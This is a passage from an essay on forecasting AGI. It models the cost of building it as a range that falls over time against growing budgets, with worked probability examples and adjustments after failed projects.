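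This is a good defence for someone who knows nothing about progress since 1956, but nobody forecasting today is in that position. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version lowers its chance by 2036 from 4% to less than 3%, because it counts six more years without AGI as failures. Over those six years, AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to doing a quarter of the research at a leading AI company, by that company's own estimate. The model excludes such evidence by design. It is still a useful reply to anyone who thinks that 70 years of failure make AGI in the next decade almost impossible.

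### A spread of costs in place of one curve

Under uncertainty of this kind, a forecaster replaces the single cost C(t) with a range of possible costs, each with its own crossing date. Cheaper chips and better methods lower the whole range over time. If the possible costs today run from x to y, spread evenly over orders of magnitude, the chance that a project can afford AGI by year t is

(ln(B0/x) + (k + g)·t) / ln(y/x)

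as long as the result is between 0 and 1. Take the range of $10 billion to $100 trillion again, with a $10 billion budget that doubles every two years and a cost that halves every two years. The chance then rises by 7.5 percentage points a year, from zero now to 100% after 13.3 years. The single estimate of $10 trillion gave a date exactly ten years away.

The forecaster can also allow for the possibility that no amount of money would be enough to build AGI. If the forecaster gives this a 50% chance at every date in the period, the probability of AGI rises by only 3.8 percentage points a year and never exceeds 50%. Yampolskiy would set the chance that no amount is enough to zero. For an atomic bomb in 1932, that chance should have been close to 100%.

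Failed attempts raise the lower end of the plausible cost range. If a well-run project spends $50 billion today and fails, the cost of AGI today is probably more than $50 billion. Four years later AGI would cost a quarter as much, so if another $50 billion project fails then, today's cost must be above $200 billion. The plausible range shrinks from 10,000-fold to 500-fold, but its median rises from $1 trillion to about $4.5 trillion. If the forecaster started with a 50% chance that no sum would be enough, the two failures raise it to about 60%.

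These adjustments assume that the failed projects used a method that could have worked. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies how to divide effort between approaches when a failure could mean either a bad approach or a hard problem. If the two $50 billion projects failed because they shared a bad approach, a third project with a better one might still succeed for $20 billion. The forecaster should lower the probability of the cheaper outcomes without ruling them out, and should lower it less after two failures of the same approach than after failures of two different ones.
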